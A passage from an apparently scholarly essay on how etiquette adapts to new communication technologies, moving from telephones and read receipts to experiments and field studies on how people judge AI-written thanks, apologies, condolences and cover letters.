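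Invitations show how etiquette adjusted gradually. An old newspaper column, reprinted in Etiquipedia's *Etiquette and Invitations by Phone* (2025), reported that the prejudice against inviting people by telephone was fading fast, even for formal parties. Hostesses liked getting an answer at once rather than days later. But anyone who received a written invitation still had to reply in writing, partly because a maid might forget to pass on a spoken message. People still had a duty to answer properly, but the proper form of the answer now depended on how the invitation was sent.

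Later generations learned telephone manners at school. Sternheimer (2015), in *Telephone Etiquette and Social Change*, remembers a film from second grade that taught children to say hello first, take turns, avoid interrupting and never hang up without saying goodbye. These rules gave listeners a way to show attention by voice alone, though a caller could now pretend to listen while reading the newspaper. The rules replaced visible signs of attention without weakening the duty to listen, which suggests that only the signs were conventional.

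### Being reachable

Before answering machines, a caller who got no answer had to try again. With a machine, the person who had been out knew about the call and was expected to return it. Many callers in the 1970s and 1980s disliked talking to a tape and hung up, and some thought it was rude of the owner to expect it. By the late 1990s most American households had a machine or voicemail, and callers were more likely to be annoyed by someone who had neither. The evidence for this reversal is mostly advice columns and people's memories, so the timing is uncertain.

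Answering machines also let people listen to a caller before deciding whether to pick up. Victorians had a polite way of screening visitors too. When a servant said that the mistress was "not at home", both servant and visitor usually understood that she might be upstairs, so the phrase deceived nobody who knew the custom. An unanswered telephone was more ambiguous, and callers began asking in their messages whether anybody was there.

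The new custom was not permanent either. In 2013 Nick Bilton, a technology columnist at the *New York Times*, described voicemail as a waste of the recipient's time and complained about people who emailed only "thank you". This was one man's opinion, but it fits a prediction of the signalling models: when thanks take almost no effort to send, they may be worth less to the recipient than the seconds it takes to read them.

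Mobile phones created a conflict between the duty to pay attention to the people in the room and the duty to be available to everyone who might call. In a survey of 3,217 adults published in 2015 by the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, 88 per cent thought it was generally wrong to use a phone at a family dinner, while 77 per cent saw nothing wrong with using one while walking down the street. Most respondents (82 per cent) said that phones hurt the conversation at gatherings at least occasionally, but 89 per cent of phone owners had used theirs at the most recent gathering they attended.

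The survey's questions do not quite match, so the answers do not establish that nearly everyone breaks a norm that nearly everyone accepts. Many people had used their phone for the group's benefit, for example to take a photograph or look something up, and a gathering need not be a family dinner. The survey is stronger evidence that people had worked out different rules for different places within about twenty years of the mobile phone becoming common. The idea that companions deserve attention had not generally collapsed.

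It is harder to establish whether a phone does harm just by lying on the table. In 2013 the psychologists Andrew Przybylski and Netta Weinstein asked 37 pairs of strangers to talk for ten minutes with either a phone or a notebook lying nearby. Pairs near the phone felt less close afterwards. In a second experiment, with 34 pairs, the phone made a difference when they discussed the most meaningful events of their year but not when they discussed plastic Christmas trees.

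These samples were small, and later results are mixed. Allred and Crowley found in 2017 that a phone's presence did not reduce people's satisfaction with a conversation, though people who remembered seeing one were less satisfied. The following year, Crowley and other colleagues failed to replicate the original finding. Ryan Dwyer and colleagues (2018) studied a more ordinary setting, in which about 300 people ate in a café with friends or family, some with their phones on the table and others with them put away. Those with phones out were more distracted and enjoyed the meal slightly less. This is better evidence that using a phone interferes with attention than that an idle phone does.

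### Seen but not answered

In November 2014 the messaging service WhatsApp began to show two blue ticks once the recipient had opened a message. A sender who got no reply could now tell that the recipient had seen the message, and often when, instead of having to guess. So many users disliked this that WhatsApp soon let them switch the ticks off, but those who did could no longer see other people's.

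The sender of a letter could not tell when it had been read. WhatsApp's blue ticks show senders that a message has been opened, so they can tell when a recipient falsely claims not to have seen it, much as mobile phones removed the excuse of being out. But the ticks don't show whether the recipient took in the message. A quick "so sorry, that's awful" can satisfy the sender even if the recipient barely read what she wrote. If people come to demand fast replies, they may get less attention as a result.

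Some of the pressure to reply quickly is probably imaginary. In 2021 Laura Giurge and Vanessa Bohns published eight experiments, with about 4,000 participants, on work emails sent outside working hours. Recipients consistently thought senders expected a faster answer than they did, which added to the recipients' stress. The gap narrowed when the sender added that the matter was not urgent. Like the landlords who misjudged each other's views of unmarried couples, people may be obeying a rule that few of them endorse. If so, they have no duty to hurry on either Valentini's account or the deflationary view, since a late reply would disappoint nobody.

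### Birthdays without remembering

Birthday greetings used to show that the sender had remembered the date or at least written it down. Facebook made both unnecessary by displaying friends' birthdays each morning beside a box for a greeting. The professional network LinkedIn later offered prewritten congratulations that users could send with a click.

Bimal Viswanath and colleagues (2009) studied more than 60,000 Facebook users in New Orleans and concluded that birthday reminders prompted more than half of the messages between friends who rarely interacted. The reminders evidently produced greetings that people would not otherwise have sent. Such greetings may involve little thought. In 2011 David Plotz, then editor of the magazine *Slate*, changed his birthday on Facebook three times in one month. Over a hundred people congratulated him on each of the first two false birthdays, many of them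 on both, and about seventy on the third.

Few people seem to have felt deceived by birthday greetings on Facebook. Users all received the same reminders, so they knew how little a greeting proved. The recipient still learned that an old classmate was alive and friendly, which may be all either of them wanted. Closer friends could telephone or send a card, which by then stood out more. Facebook greetings were mostly an addition to these calls and cards, though they probably made silence from a regular user slightly more noticeable.

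### How closely a chatbot resembles these devices

Some of these inventions copied or carried words, while others supplied them. They also differed in whether the recipient could tell that one had been used. Both differences matter for chatbots, which write a message for one particular person and leave no reliable sign that they wrote it.

| | Who composes the words? | Fitted to the recipient? | Can the recipient usually tell? |
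|---|---|---|---|
| Typewriter | Sender | Yes | Yes |
| Printed card | Card company | No | Yes |
| Numbered telegram phrase | Telegraph company | No | Yes |
| Signature machine | Sender or staff | Sometimes | No |
| Model letter | Manual, with sender's changes | Partly | Sometimes |
| Secretary or ghostwriter | Another person | Yes | No |
| Chatbot | Chatbot, on sender's instructions | Yes | No |

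The typewriter is a poor guide to how chatbots might affect letters, though people often cite it. A friend who typed a condolence letter could still share his own memories in his own words, and the mourner could see that he had typed it. If she disliked typing, she could say so, and her friends could gradually agree on what was acceptable. A chatbot changes the letter's content and wording, and she may never learn that her friend used one, so she may not know there is anything to discuss.

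Secretaries and ghostwriters are the closest precedent for AI that writes people's messages. In November 1864 Lydia Bixby, a widow in Boston, received a letter of condolence from Abraham Lincoln, who had heard that five of her sons had died in the Civil War, though only two had. Admirers came to regard it as one of the finest letters in English. Historians have argued for about a century over whether Lincoln's secretary John Hay wrote it. In a 2019 study, Jack Grieve and colleagues compared the letter with both men's known writing and concluded that the author was almost certainly Hay. If they are right, a personal letter of condolence by Hay passed as Lincoln's for generations, and its quality gave nobody reason to suspect otherwise.

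But the precedent differs from mass use of chatbots in two ways. First, secretaries cost money, so only a small minority of people could have their private letters written for them, and the bereaved woman could safely assume that her friends wrote their own notes. Cheap, fluent help for everybody removes the basis for that assumption, and people already send AI-written greetings to friends and relatives. Second, a secretary is a person. Hay had to think about Mrs Bixby and her sons to write to her, and if Lincoln read the draft, two people gave her some attention. With a chatbot, a mourner can receive a note even if nobody has thought about her for longer than it takes to type her name.

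Public letter-writers are a partial exception to the first point. In many countries, people who could not write have paid a scribe to write down, and often to phrase, their messages to family. These letters were personal and common among ordinary people, and they seem to have caused little offence, presumably because the family knew that the sender could not write and had gone to some trouble to be heard. Open use of a chatbot by someone who struggles with words is quite similar, but secret use by someone who could easily have written the note is more like Rumsfeld's machine.

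### What the history can support

People have long argued that new ways of communicating always meet objections and always become accepted, but at least one example used to support this is false. Wondermark's *True Stuff* quotes a scholar who says that people grieved over the typewriter and, before that, over the envelope. A defender of the typewriter made the same argument in 1898, comparing objections to typing with an earlier prejudice against gummed envelopes. Pessimists Archive notes that the incident he cited never happened.

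Even when the anecdotes are true, collections of them are biased toward objections that faded. The objection to typed letters now seems quaint for that reason, while people don't think of objections they still hold as history. It is still rude to send a close friend printed thanks for sitting with a dying parent, and most people still disapprove of phones at family dinners. An objection may also disappear because the people who remembered the older practice have died, which does not show that they were wrong about its value.

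The sources are also socially biased. Etiquette books record what their writers recommended to fairly prosperous people, many of whom had servants, and newspapers look for the angriest relatives. Nearly all the cases here are American or British.

Separating the effects of technology from other changes at the time is harder still. Chief Marketer's *Americans Like Direct Mail* reports that personal mail fell from 1.6 to 1.2 pieces per household a week between the postal surveys of 1987 and 1997. Fewer than a fifth of American households had internet access in 1997, so email can hardly explain most of that fall. Cheaper long-distance calls may have contributed, and so may the growing number of women with paid jobs, if women did most of the writing. In Mazzone's figures for 2022, households with internet access sent fewer letters than those without, but far more Christmas and other holiday cards.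 They were also richer and better educated, and either difference could matter more than internet access.

Manners also change without new technology. In the late nineteenth century, respectable Americans wore mourning for fixed periods based on how closely they were related to the dead person, whatever they felt. By the early 1920s, many wore black for an aunt or cousin only if they had loved her, and some had given up mourning dress altogether. The preference for sincere feeling over prescribed signs of grief had grown stronger. If that preference changes again over the next few decades, people may judge AI-written condolences differently for reasons that have little to do with AI.

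In *America Calling*, Fischer followed three towns in northern California from 1890 to 1940, so he could compare places as well as periods. He found that people mainly used the telephone to do more of what they already wanted to do, such as keeping up with friends, and that it had not remade social life. Commonplace's *Reading Our E-mail* similarly says that the meaning of email depends on how people use it and talk about it. A study of chatbots on Fischer's model would need communities that adopted them at different times. It would also need a way to find out who had used one, a problem Fischer did not have because a household either had a telephone or did not.

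## Experiments on how people judge AI-written messages

Experimenters can show everyone the same message, tell some readers that AI wrote it, and ask them all what they think of the sender. The experimenters do not have to find out who has used a chatbot, and any difference between the groups must come from what readers believe about the message, not its wording.

Researchers often report such differences as Cohen's *d*, the gap between two groups' average ratings divided by the typical spread of ratings within a group. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one.

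A reader may think less of a sender because she decides that his message is weaker evidence about him than it seemed, as the signalling models predict, or because she blames him for doing something he should not have done. Only blame is good evidence of a social norm, because people enforce norms by criticism.

### Airbnb hosts and a friend called Taylor

In 2019 Maurice Jakesch and colleagues asked people online how far they trusted various Airbnb hosts after reading the hosts' profiles. In the first of three experiments, some participants believed that the hosts had written all the profiles and others believed that an AI system had. The two groups trusted the hosts about equally. In the other two experiments, participants thought they were reading a mixture, and they trusted a host less if they suspected, or a label stated, that AI had written the profile. The researchers called this the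 replicant effect. (Replicants are the artificial humans in the film *Blade Runner*.)

Jess Hohenstein and colleagues (2023) had 219 pairs of people discuss a policy question in a live text chat. They offered some participants suggested replies, which made up about one in seven of the messages those participants sent. People felt closer to partners who used more of the suggestions and found those partners more cooperative. But they gave lower ratings to partners they *suspected* of using suggestions. The researchers could not assign suspicion at random, so a partner's coldness may have caused the suspicion rather than the reverse.

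In the same year, Bingjie Liu and colleagues published an experiment in which 208 adults imagined telling a friend called Taylor about something in their lives, such as a quarrel with a colleague, and then read Taylor's reply. Participants who learned that AI had helped with the reply thought Taylor had made less effort, and they were less satisfied with the friendship and less sure of it. Participants reacted in much the same way when another person had helped. Battisti suggested that people should perhaps judge a friend's help with an apology more severely than they do, but these participants already disliked outside help, whether from AI or a person. If their reaction is typical, AI threatens a general custom of answering friends in one's own words.

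### Weaker evidence or a worse person

Khadpe and colleagues designed two experiments to test whether readers blame a sender for using AI or only discount the message as evidence about the sender. If they blame the sender, a label that mentions AI should lower their opinion of him whatever he wrote. If they only discount the message, the label should not harm someone whose message is unpleasant, and might even help him.

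In the first experiment, 119 participants imagined that they and a friend, John, had worked on plans for a neighbourhood fair, and that other residents had harshly criticised the plans. John then sent either an apology or a message blaming the participant, and half the participants saw a note that AI had helped write parts of it. All participants rated from 1 to 9 how likely a warm person would be to write like this, and how likely a cold person would be. The researchers divided the first rating by the sum of both, so a score of 0.5 means the message doesn't help distinguish warm people from cold ones. The apology scored 0.75 without the note and 0.50 with it. The blaming message's score rose from 0.39 to 0.50 with the note, though this smaller change could be due to chance.

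In the second experiment, 280 people rated John's warmth directly on a scale from 1 to 7. The researchers added a message of thanks and one in which John bragged about his own contribution.

| John's message | Warmth without label | Warmth with AI label |
|---|---|---|
| Thanks | 5.59 | 4.76 |
| Apology | 5.83 | 4.75 |
| Brag | 4.08 | 4.31 |
| Blame | 4.08 | 4.22 |

The published averages and spreads imply large effect sizes, about 0.9 for thanks and 1.3 for apologies. The slight rises for bragging and blaming could easily be due to chance, since each group had only about 35 people. The experiment is therefore good evidence that the label does not harm every sender, but little evidence that it helps rude ones. John was also rated higher for labelled thanks than for an unlabelled brag, so the label did not remove all the benefit of thanking.

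When the researchers asked why John had used AI, participants mostly gave forgiving answers. Of the 145 reasons counted, 73 were that he needed help finding words and 52 concerned his situation, such as a delicate subject or a lack of time. Only 11 were laziness and 9 a lack of regard for the other person. Participants who saw the label rated him less competent, at 4.09 on average compared with 4.70 without it, but they seem to have thought that he wrote badly rather than that he had broken a rule.

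This tolerance may depend on how much John delegated, because the label mentioned AI use in only parts of the message. In *Blissful (A)Ignorance*, Jiaqi Zhu and Andras Molnar told one group of readers that a sender, Alex, had used a chatbot for an entire email and changed nothing. These readers thought far worse of Alex than readers who believed he had written every word himself (*d* = 1.69). With an effect of this size, about 95 per cent of the second group would rate Alex above the first group's average. One participant, who had imagined receiving the email as thanks from a close friend, said they would have been "very upset and hurt" that the friend had not taken the time to thank them himself.

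That reaction sounds like blame, but the ratings cannot confirm it. Zhu and Molnar averaged ten traits, from friendly to skilled, into one score, and a reader who merely discounted the email would also rate the sender lower on most of them. In their second experiment, according to *People remain “blissfully ignorant” of AI use in everyday messages* (Dolan, 2026), two beliefs about the sender statistically accounted for the whole penalty. Readers thought he had put in little mental effort and that the text did not accurately reflect what he felt. These beliefs correspond closely to personal acknowledgment and sincerity. But the researchers measured them after telling readers about the AI, so readers may have formed a bad opinion first and found reasons for it afterwards.

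### How much help is acceptable

In 2023, Ella Glikson and Omri Asscher compared different uses of AI in apologies. Zhu and Molnar report that participants found AI-assisted apologies less authentic and sincere, and were less willing to forgive the sender. These effects were weaker when the sender had used AI only to translate the apology or correct its grammar. This pattern roughly matches Battisti's distinction between correcting a message and composing it.

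Professionals may also accept light AI help with a message but doubt the sincerity of someone who relies on it heavily. PsyPost's *Managers who use AI to write emails seen as less sincere* describes a study, led by Peter Cardon, in which 1,158 American professionals judged an email congratulating a team on reaching its goals. Each participant read one of eight scenarios, which varied in how much AI had contributed and whether the email came from the participant or their supervisor. With light assistance, 83 per cent considered the supervisor sincere, but with heavy assistance only 40 to 52 per cent did. Participants were more lenient about their own use, and rated it similarly however much AI had contributed.

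Sahebi, Formosa and Bankins (2026) ran a preregistered experiment, meaning that they fixed their analysis plan before collecting data. Their 547 participants rated communication lower both when AI had written it and when AI had only assisted a human writer.

Better wording does not obviously make up for the loss. *How warm-versus competent-toned AI apologies affect trust and forgiveness* reports an experiment with 464 people on apologies like those organisations issue in a crisis. Participants considered an apology more sincere when they believed a human had written it, and a warm tone made human apologies more effective. Organisations employ people to draft their apologies, so few participants can have expected a spontaneous apology, but they still seem to have wanted a person to write it.

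### Readers who are not told

People who receive real messages are seldom told whether AI wrote them, so Zhu and Molnar compared participants who were told how Alex had written the email with participants who were not. They recruited 647 Americans in late 2024 without mentioning AI. Each participant read one email of about 230 words, which was either thanks from a close friend, a nanny's application, a cover letter or feedback from a colleague. ChatGPT had in fact written all four. In the table below, 0 is the average rating across all participants and 1 is roughly one standard deviation.

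| What readers knew | Average impression of Alex |
|---|---|
| Alex wrote every word | 0.39 |
| Nothing about how Alex wrote it | 0.43 |
| Either Alex or a chatbot wrote it | 0.13 |
| A chatbot wrote all of it | −0.94 |

Readers given no information about whether Alex had used AI judged him about as favourably as readers who believed he had written every word (*d* = 0.07, indistinguishable from zero). They did not seem to have considered AI. Mentioning that he might have used it made readers' opinions of him slightly lower.

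The figures also give a rough estimate of how strongly readers suspected Alex of using a chatbot once the researchers had raised the possibility. Suppose that an unsure reader averages the opinions she would hold if she knew who wrote the email, weighting each by how likely she thinks it is that a person or a chatbot did. The full drop, from 0.39 to −0.94, is 1.33, and unsure readers' opinions dropped by 0.26, about a fifth of that. They therefore judged Alex as if there were a 19 per cent chance that a chatbot had written the email. For the friend's thanks, the figure was 18 per cent.

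Zhu and Molnar call this naive, because 46 per cent of the same participants had used AI to write or edit a message to someone in the previous two weeks. But people who sometimes use AI may still write most of their messages without it. On average, participants had used it for messages on 2.25 of the past 14 days, or 16 per cent, and they presumably wrote other messages unaided on those days. Some had used it only to edit their own drafts. The unsure readers' suspicion of 19 per cent may therefore have been about right or even too high. "Naive" better describes the uninformed readers, who made no allowance for AI.

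Participants also guessed, on average, that 42 per cent of Americans had ever used AI to write or edit a message, but that only 34 per cent of their own friends, relatives and close colleagues had. The lower guess may be wishful thinking, but it could also be correct, because people who take online surveys probably use chatbots more than their relatives do.

Seven months later, Zhu and Molnar repeated the experiment with 654 new participants and different messages, including a dating profile and texts apologising for a cancelled dinner. Again, people did not suspect AI unless someone mentioned it. Dolan quotes Molnar as most surprised that people who often sent AI-written messages were no more suspicious than anyone else. In the first experiment, heavier users guessed that more other people used AI, but they apparently did not apply this belief to the email they read.

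A convention can therefore last longer than Lewis's conditions might suggest. Someone may believe that many people use chatbots and still read each letter as if its sender had written it, as the woman with the condolence note in her drawer could have done. Lewis required people to expect conformity from one another, but he did not say what happens when their general beliefs differ from their expectations in particular cases.

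People do not seem to suspect AI in official messages either. In *The disclosure dilemma*, Long (2025) tested public health messages on 1,500 people, who did not suspect AI in professional-quality text when nobody mentioned it.

### Why senders keep quiet

In 13 experiments, Schilke and Reimann (2025), in *The transparency dilemma*, found that people who disclosed their use of AI were consistently trusted less. The University of Arizona, where both researchers work, reports in *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows* that the experiments had over 5,000 participants in total. It also reports that trust fell by 16 per cent when a professor disclosed using AI for grading, 18 per cent when a company disclosed using it for advertising and 20 per cent when a graphic designer told clients about using it.

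The experiments mostly used professional tasks, not personal messages, but they ruled out several explanations that might also apply to a letter. Rewording the disclosure or making it compulsory did not prevent the loss of trust. People who liked technology still penalised AI users, though less. A general dislike of algorithms did not fully explain the loss either. Glessmer (2025), a university teacher, notes in a blog summary of the paper that participants trusted a person who used AI even less than an AI that did the same task alone. If they had only been worried about the AI's mistakes, they should have trusted the person at least as much, since a person can correct those mistakes. They seem to have expected something of the person that they did not expect of a machine.

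Trust fell furthest when a third party exposed the AI use. Long found a similar pattern with health messages. Readers who were told at the start that AI had written the message found it less credible and remembered 17 per cent less of it, but the institution's reputation did not suffer. Readers who found out afterwards trusted the institution substantially less.

These findings seem to conflict with a study in the *British Journal of Psychology*, described by Setionago (2026) in *Study reveals a double standard in how we view AI-assisted communication*. Participants who directly compared open and secret use of AI preferred open use. But they knew that both senders had used AI, so secrecy could only count against the one who hid it. In ordinary life, a successful secret user appears to have written the message unaided, so people can sincerely prefer openness and still trust the secret user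 most.

A sender who cares only about being trusted should therefore often stay silent about using AI. Suppose he loses 1 unit of trust if he discloses it, 2 if he hides it and is found out, and none if he hides it successfully. He should then hide it unless he thinks the chance of being found out is more than one half. Zhu and Molnar's results suggest that readers rarely wonder whether a message was written with AI, so most of the loss of trust falls on senders who disclose.

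People who openly let a chatbot write their condolences could help change the convention, acting like the committed minority in Centola's naming game, but the disclosure penalty discourages them from admitting it. If they hide their use of chatbots instead of stopping, the convention might seem more widely followed than it is.

### Imagined friends and fixed wording

Most of these participants judged imaginary senders. Zhu and Molnar asked people to imagine that Alex was a close friend, and Khadpe and colleagues asked them to imagine a strong bond with John. Hohenstein and colleagues observed real conversations, but between people who weren't friends. A woman who has known her friend for twenty years has other evidence of whether he cares, so learning that he used a chatbot might not change her mind much. It might also hurt her much more than an imagined scenario can show.

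The samples are also narrow, since nearly all participants with a reported location were Americans recruited online. Khadpe and colleagues acknowledge that Americans may place unusual value on expressing themselves without help. An AI label might matter less where families have long paid scribes to phrase their letters.

Participants also usually judged just one message, once. A single rating captures a first reaction, which may soon fade or turn into a lasting grievance. It also leaves out what the reader does next. Someone who rates a sender one point lower for warmth might still accept his apology, and a mourner might answer a condolence note and think no more about it.

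These experiments keep the wording the same to test the effect of labels, so they don't measure how AI changes the messages themselves. Chen and Chen (2026), in *LLM Polishing as Dynamic Range Compression of Social Signals*, examined this using software instead of human readers. They had four small language models polish thousands of messages that people had already rated for qualities such as politeness, empathy and hostility, then measured how well other models could recover the original ratings from the polished versions.

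When the heaviest polisher, Llama-3.1-8B, edited the messages, the reading models kept 95 per cent of their ability to rank them by empathy, but only 67 per cent for politeness and 42 per cent for hostility. A lighter polisher, which changed about a tenth of the words, barely reduced this ability. Heavy polishing might therefore preserve signs of how much the writer of a condolence note sympathised, but hide that the writer of an apology was still furious. Hiding the anger could be kind, or it could keep the recipient from learning that the quarrel was not over.

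Chen and Chen found limits to how well readers can adjust when they know that everyone polishes their messages. Retraining a reading model on polished text recovered only 39 per cent of the lost information about hostility, and telling another model that AI had polished the messages recovered just 6 per cent. Polishing can make a mildly irritated message and a hostile one nearly identical, so no reader can tell them apart from the text alone. Human readers might do better because they know the sender and the history of the quarrel.

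### When AI use becomes ordinary

A penalty for AI-written thanks is evidence that many people still expect senders to write their own, but not that this expectation will last. Early complaints about typewritten letters likewise didn't show that handwriting would last. To learn whether the penalty depends on convention, researchers need to vary how common people believe AI use to be, or follow the same people as it becomes more common.

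Few of these experiments do either. Jakesch's 2019 experiment still comes closest to the first. His participants penalised AI-written profiles when they thought some hosts had written their own, but not when they thought AI had written all of them. We would expect this result if people judge a host against what other hosts do. Such comparisons also help explain why later experiments found large penalties after showing people just one message. Those participants probably compared the sender with people they knew, most of whom they believed wrote for themselves.

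The result is suggestive, but an Airbnb profile is closer to an advertisement than to a letter of condolence. Participants who thought AI wrote every profile may also have paid less attention to that fact because they had nothing to contrast the profiles with. And equal trust in all the hosts does not mean readers would be equally content in both cases. If every condolence note came from a chatbot, a mourner might not blame any particular friend but still feel that she had lost something.

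In a later experiment, reported in *How Does AI Disclosure Shape Trust?*, Schilke and Reimann showed 94 people a manager's letter dismissing an employee. Participants trusted the manager less if they saw that he had drafted it with ChatGPT (*d* = 0.46). They also thought his working practices less typical, a belief that should change as AI spreads. Those who thought so tended to see him as less committed to his job and less authentic. Schilke and Reimann propose that unusual behaviour makes people look more critically at effort and sincerity. As AI use becomes routine, it may prompt this scrutiny less often, and people might never consider their moral objections.

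If this is right, much of the penalty depends on what people consider normal. But Schilke and Reimann measured typicality without varying it, and they accept that the order of these judgments is unproven. When they analysed all three judgments side by side, commitment and authenticity were each linked to trust, but typicality had no detectable link of its own. People who no longer find AI use strange could still conclude that a manager who delegates a dismissal letter to AI does not care enough. In the University of Arizona's *Being honest about using AI at work makes people trust you less*, the same researchers say it is unclear whether the penalty will fade.

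Zhu and Molnar's two experiments come closest to tracking change over time, but they cover only seven months, and the second used different people and different messages. They show that suspicion had not become automatic by mid-2025. Neither experiment followed people who learned that a friend had been using a chatbot, an experience that might change how a person reads later messages.

An experiment on a different norm shows how researchers could test this more directly. In 2009 Cristina Bicchieri and Erte Xiao had people divide a sum of money with a stranger. Beforehand, some learned what earlier participants had done, some learned what earlier participants thought people ought to do, and some learned both. When the two conflicted, what others had done had more influence. People who heard that most others had been selfish tended to be selfish too, even if they also heard that most others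 approved of sharing equally.

A similar experiment on condolence notes could tell different groups that 10, 50 or 90 per cent of a mourner's friends had used chatbots to write theirs, and separately tell them whether those friends thought this acceptable. Participants would then say what they inferred about one friend, whether he had wronged the mourner, and whether they would write their own note. If blame disappeared once nearly everyone used chatbots and approved of it, the duty to write one's own note would look largely conventional. If participants still blamed a friend who hadn't thought about the mourner, they would be holding him to a duty to care about the mourner, which the custom of writing one's own note had only helped people express. Bicchieri and Xiao's result suggests that participants might change how they write their own notes before they change their opinions.

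## AI use outside the laboratory and what people accept

Nobody knows what share of condolence notes chatbots write, because friends rarely mention using one and researchers cannot collect private letters in large numbers. Researchers can compare public documents from before and after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. They can also observe the choices of readers with money at stake, such as employers comparing written applications. For messages between friends and partners, most of the evidence is what people say about their own and each other's behavior.

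### How much writing involves AI

Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Widespread Adoption of Large Language Model-Assisted Writing Across Society*, estimated how much of the text in collections of complaints, press releases and job advertisements from January 2022 to September 2024 AI had helped to write. They made an estimate for each collection without trying to identify individual AI-assisted documents. Such estimates work because language models use some words more often than people do. Suppose a word appears in 1 per cent of sentences written by people and 5 per cent of sentences written by chatbots. If it appears in 2 per cent of the sentences in this year's complaints, chatbots probably wrote about a quarter of all the sentences in those complaints, since three quarters of 1 plus a quarter of 5 is 2. The real calculation combines many words.

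Other researchers have since made estimates for social media. *AI Writing on Social Media Is Associated with Greater Engagement and Productivity* (Wu, Ng and colleagues, 2026) cites one for LinkedIn, and Chen and Chen cite several for other sites.

| Kind of writing | Share with signs of AI | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| Long posts on LinkedIn | over 40% | Wu and colleagues |
| Posts on Medium and Quora | about 38% | Chen and Chen |
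| Corporate press releases | up to 24% | Liang and colleagues |
| Complaints about financial firms | about 18% | Liang and colleagues |
| United Nations press releases | nearly 14% | Liang and colleagues |
| Job advertisements by small firms | just under 10% | Liang and colleagues |
| Posts on Reddit | under 3% | Chen and Chen |

These figures come from different years and methods, so the order of the rows is only a rough guide. The low figures are also uncertain. *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* (2025) puts the share across all LinkedIn job advertisements at about 3 per cent, but the same kind of estimate gave 1.8 per cent in a test on complaints written before ChatGPT, when the true share was zero.

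Liang and colleagues found that growth had levelled off by 2024. Either most people who wanted to use AI for these documents were already doing so, or text from newer models had become harder to detect.

Most of this writing is public or commercial, and few people care who phrased a press release. The gap between LinkedIn and Reddit suggests that people use AI more when promoting themselves than when chatting, though AI text is also harder to detect in short posts. Figures for press releases don't show how often people use AI to write condolences.

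ChatGPT's own records give more direct evidence about private life. In 2025 the economist Aaron Chatterji and colleagues, some of them at OpenAI, used software to sort about a million conversations by topic. Roughly 8 per cent of users' messages asked for help with personal writing or communication. With hundreds of millions of users, that amounts to a great deal of correspondence, but the category includes both love letters and emails to landlords, and the records do not show what people finally sent. Haupt, in *Stop Letting AI Run Your Social Life*, describes uses beyond drafting, such as asking a chatbot what a passive-aggressive text meant or how to end a relationship.

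### What employers did about cover letters

Job applications are the best-documented case of a written signal losing its value. Galdin and Silbert used records from Freelancer.com, where people bid for small jobs and send a short written proposal with each bid. They analysed 2.7 million applications for about 61,000 coding jobs between January 2021 and July 2024.

To measure how closely each proposal fitted the job, they had a language model score it on nine questions. Five were about tailoring, such as whether the applicant had clearly read the details of the advertisement, and these counted double. An applicant who had pasted in an old proposal almost unchanged got no points for tailoring. The site's records also showed how long applicants took to apply after opening an advertisement. Before ChatGPT, the average was about a minute and a half, and applicants who took longer wrote more closely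 tailored proposals.

Before ChatGPT, making a proposal one standard deviation more tailored improved an applicant's chances with employers as much as asking for $26 less. By spring 2024, this had fallen to $15. The true fall was steeper because AI had also spread the scores out, so one standard deviation covered more points. The value of each point of tailoring dropped from about $9.20 to $3.30, or by nearly two thirds.

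The employers had good reason to change their minds. Among proposals written with the site's own AI tool, the more tailored ones had taken less time, so a close fit to the advertisement no longer showed that anyone had read it carefully. A close fit also no longer predicted that the applicant would finish the job successfully.

Galdin and Silbert then built a model of the market and removed the written signal entirely. In the simulation, employers hired the most able fifth of applicants 19 per cent less often and the least able fifth 14 per cent more often. In the real market, employers still paid something for a tailored proposal.

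Cui, Dias and Ye (2025), in *Signaling in the Age of AI*, also studied Freelancer.com and found that employers began to discount cover letters within six months of the AI tool's arrival. This change was much faster than those seen with typewriters or greeting cards. The finding also seems to contradict the experiments in which readers did not suspect AI until somebody mentioned it.

The difference may lie in what readers can find out afterwards. An employer who reads dozens of proposals side by side notices that they have all improved at once, and he soon learns whether the person he hired can write code. After her father's death, a mourner reads only a few notes and seldom learns which of the writers had thought about him, so she has little chance to discover that notes mean less than they did. The cover letter case shows that the signalling models can describe real behaviour, but mourners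 might take years to make an adjustment that employers made in months.

Employers on the site also had little moral reason to care who wrote a proposal. They could stop paying more for applicants who tailored their proposals and look at ratings or past work instead. A convention like this can fail without giving anyone a grievance, except perhaps the good applicants who write well.

### Longer posts and milder messages

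People have an incentive to use AI on social media. Wu and colleagues analysed 995,629 LinkedIn posts from June 2025 to February 2026, using software that scores a text from 0 (no sign of AI) to 1. They compared posts by the same author, so that popular authors would not distort the result. A post that scored 0.1 higher received about 1.5 per cent more reactions and comments. If that held across the whole scale, a fully AI-written post would get about 16 per cent more than one written unaided.

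Readers were probably responding to other features of the AI-assisted posts rather than to the AI writing itself. These posts were longer, had fewer links and more often asked readers to comment or follow. These and a few other features statistically accounted for 92 per cent of the difference in engagement. Authors who increased their use of AI between the first and second half of the period also gained engagement, while those who cut back lost some. But this was not an experiment, and someone who starts using AI may also be putting more effort into LinkedIn in other ways.

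The study is still useful evidence about enforcement. In surveys people complain about AI "slop", and in experiments they give lower ratings to senders who use AI. But on LinkedIn, where posts usually aren't labeled as AI-written, users did not withhold likes from AI-written posts. A like is a weak form of approval, and a public post is very different from a letter, but disapproval seems unlikely to restrain a practice that readers do not notice.

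AI also changes what messages convey, though it affects some qualities more than others. In Chen and Chen's study, software readers struggled to recover hostility from polished messages, and the loss grew steadily with the amount of rewriting. Each additional 10 per cent of words changed reduced the readers' ability to rank messages by hostility by 9.7 percentage points, and by politeness by 7.8 points. For empathy, irony and general sentiment, the drop was under one point. Polishing therefore mostly removes rudeness rather than flattening emotion in general.

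People ask chatbots to polish messages so that they sound better, and this can remove hostile language. In Chen and Chen's study, the tool that edited most heavily deleted swearing from 82 per cent of the messages that contained any. In one example, a sneer about a "drunk moron" became a bland remark that another incident was only a matter of time. Chen and Chen also simulated a reader trying to find the most hostile people in a group where half polished their messages. The reader found 73 per cent of the hostile people who wrote unaided and 6 per cent of those who used AI.

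In a smaller finding that matters more for condolences, the same polisher made messages sound more distressed, most of all when the writer was calm. Someone mildly sorry to hear of a death might therefore send a note that sounds stricken. He may approve it because it reads well, without asking whether he feels that much. That would be insincere even if he had checked every fact. But the study used small models and had software rather than people read the messages, so it is unclear how far a friend would be misled.

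### Agents that send the message

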